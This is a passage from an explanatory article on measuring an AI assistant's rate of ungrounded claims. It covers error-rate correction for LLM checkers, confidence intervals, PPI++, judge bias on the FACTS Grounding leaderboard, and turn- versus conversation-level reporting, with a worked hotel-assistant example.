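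For the hotel, this is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80, or 5%.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity when ungrounded claims are rare. If the specificity were really 88%, the corrected rate would be 2.6%, and if it were 92%, the rate would be 7.3%. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. If the sensitivity were 80%, the corrected rate would be 5.7%. A measured rate below 10% would give a negative corrected rate, which means that chance or a wrong specificity has affected the result.

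Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the checker's error rates. They treat "correct" as the positive class. With "ungrounded" as the positive class, and without their small-sample adjustments, the standard error is:

SE = √( y(1 − y)/n + x² · sens(1 − sens)/n₁ + (1 − x)² · spec(1 − spec)/n₂ ) / (sens + spec − 1)

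Here y is the measured rate, x is the corrected rate and n is the number of claims the checker has processed. People have labelled n₁ claims as ungrounded and n₂ as grounded to measure the checker's error rates.

Suppose the checker has processed 10,000 claims. If the hotel estimated the error rates from 100 claims of each kind, the corrected rate is 5% ± 7 points, which is too wide to be useful. With 50 ungrounded and 950 grounded claims, it is 5% ± 2.5 points. With 500 of each, the margin is ± 3.2 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which is estimated from the grounded claims. The best set for measuring a rate therefore has roughly the natural mix of claims, while a set for choosing a checker needs extra ungrounded ones.

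In simulations by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, their corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw rate almost never did. On real votes comparing pairs of chatbot answers, the corrected intervals were also reliable, but 18 to 27 points wide.

### When to count by hand

A hotel with 1,000 randomly chosen claims labelled by humans could also ignore the checker and count the ungrounded ones, which gives a more precise estimate than the correction.

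| Use of 1,000 random labelled claims | 95% interval around 5% |
|---|---|
| Estimate the checker's error rates and correct its flag rate | ± 2.5 points |
| Count the ungrounded claims | ± 1.4 points |
| Combine the count with the checker's flags | ± 1.2 points |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula implies that a checker with 90% sensitivity and specificity beats counting only if between 17% and 83% of claims are ungrounded. If 5% are ungrounded, the checker would need about 96% on both measures to beat counting. They used the chatbot votes to place seven judges on this scale, and none was good enough to beat counting, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

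The combined method in the last row is called PPI++. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it in a form equivalent to:

estimate = human rate + λ · (flag rate on all claims − flag rate on labelled claims)

The weight λ that minimises the variance is about 0.3 in the hotel example. If the labelled sample happens to contain more flagged claims than usual, the method lowers the estimate slightly.

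PPI++ is better when the hotel can label a random sample of its current assistant's claims. The correction formula is still useful with an older or deliberately balanced test set, because it remains valid when the base rate changes, as long as the checker's error rates stay the same.

### How checkers distort comparisons

The error rates often change. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia tested five checkers on the validation claims of LLM-AggreFact's 11 datasets, splitting *RAGTruth* into four parts for a total of 14 datasets. Twelve of these had claims from several systems, so the researchers could compare each system's human-labelled error rate with the checkers' estimates.

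On interview summaries, two checkers had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the remaining error rate by 12.3 points and MiniCheck-RoBERTa overestimated it by 11.2 points. For whole responses, which fail if any claim is ungrounded, the gaps grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points.

The checkers also made mistakes when ranking systems. On the eight datasets with at least six systems, GPT-4 Turbo got 26% of the pairs of systems wrong on average, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B got 20% wrong. A pair counted as wrong if the checker found a significant difference that the human labels didn't show, or missed one that they did. These errors are less serious than the percentages suggest, because no checker reversed a significant difference.

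One likely cause is that checkers rely partly on shared wording. On summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the ungrounded claims that closely copied the document's phrases. They also flagged grounded claims more often when the claims were heavily paraphrased. An assistant that copies its source with small mistakes could therefore look better than one that paraphrases accurately.

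Godbole and Jia then tried to correct the estimates. They calibrated Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on one system's claims from *RAGTruth* and estimated the error rates of the other five systems. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Part of *RAGTruth* | Raw flag rate | Correction formula | Threshold tuned for zero bias | Threshold tuned for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
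| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The correction formula helped on only one part. It did worst when the calibration claims came from the system with the fewest errors, because too few of those claims were ungrounded to measure the checker's sensitivity.

Tuning for zero bias means choosing the threshold at which the number of misses equals the number of false alarms. The hotel's high threshold comes close, with 15 misses and 19 false alarms, so it flags 5.4% of claims when 5% are ungrounded. But the two counts are close only near that base rate. If the true rate doubled to 10%, the checker would flag 8.8%.

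Collot and colleagues recommend the threshold with the highest Youden's J, which is the same as tuning for balanced accuracy. This seems to contradict Godbole and Jia's result because the two methods have different aims. A high J makes the difference between two assistants easier to see, while zero bias makes one assistant's raw flag rate roughly accurate.

Applying one set of error rates to several models is risky even with plenty of labels. When Fiedler had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.18 on Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.53 on Qwen 2.5 7B's. In a biology comparison that used shared error rates, the corrected results ranked the less accurate model first with high confidence. On mathematics questions, the same judge's J was 0.64 and 0.67, so sharing error rates was easier to justify.

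A developer should therefore measure J separately for each model. If the 95% interval for the difference in J between two models excludes zero, the developer shouldn't use the same error rates for both. Even if it includes zero, using the same rates may be wrong, because a small test can easily miss a real difference.

### FACTS Grounding

Judge errors also affect the best-known public ranking of models by grounding. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 1,719 examples, 860 public and 859 private. Each example has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. People wrote the requests, which cover fields such as finance, medicine and law.

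An eligibility check first disqualifies responses that don't properly address the request. The grounding check then fails any response with at least one ungrounded claim. Version 2 lists these steps in the opposite order, but this doesn't affect the score because a response has to pass both.

Several judge models check each response, and the benchmark averages their scores. Version 1 used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than other models' answers.

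Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 2 in December 2025. It keeps the same prompts but uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives these leading scores, all for models that are now at least a year old.

| Model | Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% ± 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% ± 2.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% ± 3.3 |

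For most models, the intervals are about as wide as expected from sampling 1,719 prompts alone, so they don't seem to include the judges' errors, which are large. On 320 human-labelled responses, the published figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 ungrounded ones and GPT-5 caught 46. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly failed 17% of the grounded responses, and GPT-5 wrongly failed 27%.

If those error rates applied to every model, a perfectly grounded model would score about 78%, and a model with an ungrounded claim in every response would score about 42%. The five-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro would correspond to a true gap of about 14 points.

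However, o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini scored 29.3%, both below that 42% floor. Disqualified responses could explain some of the gap, but in version 1 they lowered scores by only 1% to 5%. More likely, the judges' error rates differ between models. The scores are therefore better for spotting large differences between models than for estimating what share of a model's answers is grounded.

### Turns and conversations

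An operator can report the share of turns with an ungrounded claim or the share of conversations with at least one such turn. If 5% of turns are ungrounded and every conversation has eight turns, the conversation rate could be from 5% to 40%, depending on how the errors cluster. If the errors are independent, it would be about 34%.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates in an audit for Thinkingbox, a system that tests agents on business tasks. The audit labels the simulated user's messages, not the assistant's answers, so it doesn't measure how often assistants invent things, but it is still a useful example of how the two rates relate.

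Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, labelled each message and debated their disagreements. They marked 1,227 of 19,390 messages (6.33%) as ungrounded. The flagged messages appeared in 895 of 9,157 conversations (9.77%). If errors were independent, roughly 12% of conversations would have had one, so the flags were somewhat clustered, partly because the rate varied from 0.4% to 23.9% depending on which assistant the simulated user was talking to.

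The conversation rate also depends on the denominator. Of the 15,000 conversations in the sample, 5,843 contained no message that the audit could label. Including them would lower the rate to 6.0%.

The audit's rates are also lower because anything already said in the conversation counted as support. If the simulated user invented an order number and repeated it, only the first mention counted as ungrounded. Under the same rule, an assistant's "Breakfast is included, as I said" would count as grounded even if nothing had supported the claim the first time.

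Two people then reviewed 60 flagged messages and 60 passed ones. One confirmed 32 of the flags and the other 30, and both confirmed all 60 passes. If about half the flags are right and the judges missed nothing, the true share of ungrounded messages is a little over 3%. But finding no misses in 60 passes is consistent with up to about 6% of all passed messages being ungrounded, which would put the true share near 9%. A larger sample of passes would have narrowed this range most.

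Turns in one conversation aren't independent, so the confidence interval should come from a bootstrap that resamples whole conversations and recalculates the rate each time. The middle 95% of those rates forms the interval. Li and colleagues use a similar method for their agents' success rates, resampling whole tasks and keeping all 20 attempts at each, but they don't use it for the audit.

Suppose the hotel has 500 conversations of eight turns each, and 5% of the turns are ungrounded. Treating the 4,000 turns as independent gives an interval of ±0.7 points. If the correlation between turns in the same conversation is 0.3, the correct interval is about ±1.2 points. For a corrected rate, the hotel should also redraw the labelled claims each time, because the checker's error rates are uncertain too.

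### What a report should contain

A report of how often a model is ungrounded should state what counted as evidence, including whether the checker allowed inferences and how it treated the assistant's earlier answers. It should name the unit (claim, answer, turn or conversation), the checker's version and prompt, and the threshold. It should also give the test set's base rate, both of the checker's error rates and the number of labels used to calculate them. It should show results for first turns and later turns in separate columns, each with its own error rates.

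For the hotel, with claims as the unit and 10,000 claims checked in each column, the figures might look like this.

| | First turns | Later turns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ungrounded among them | 50 (5%) | 60 (6%) |
| Sensitivity | 90% (45 of 50) | 80% (48 of 60) |
| Specificity | 90% (855 of 950) | 85% (799 of 940) |
| Measured rate | 14% | 19% |
| Corrected rate | 5.0% | 6.2% |
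| 95% interval | 2.5% to 7.5% | 2.5% to 9.8% |

These intervals assume independent claims, so a real report should use wider ones calculated over conversations. Even these narrower intervals overlap almost completely. The measured rate rises by five points in later turns, but most of that rise comes from the checker's extra false alarms. The hotel therefore can't conclude that its assistant invents more as a conversation goes on.
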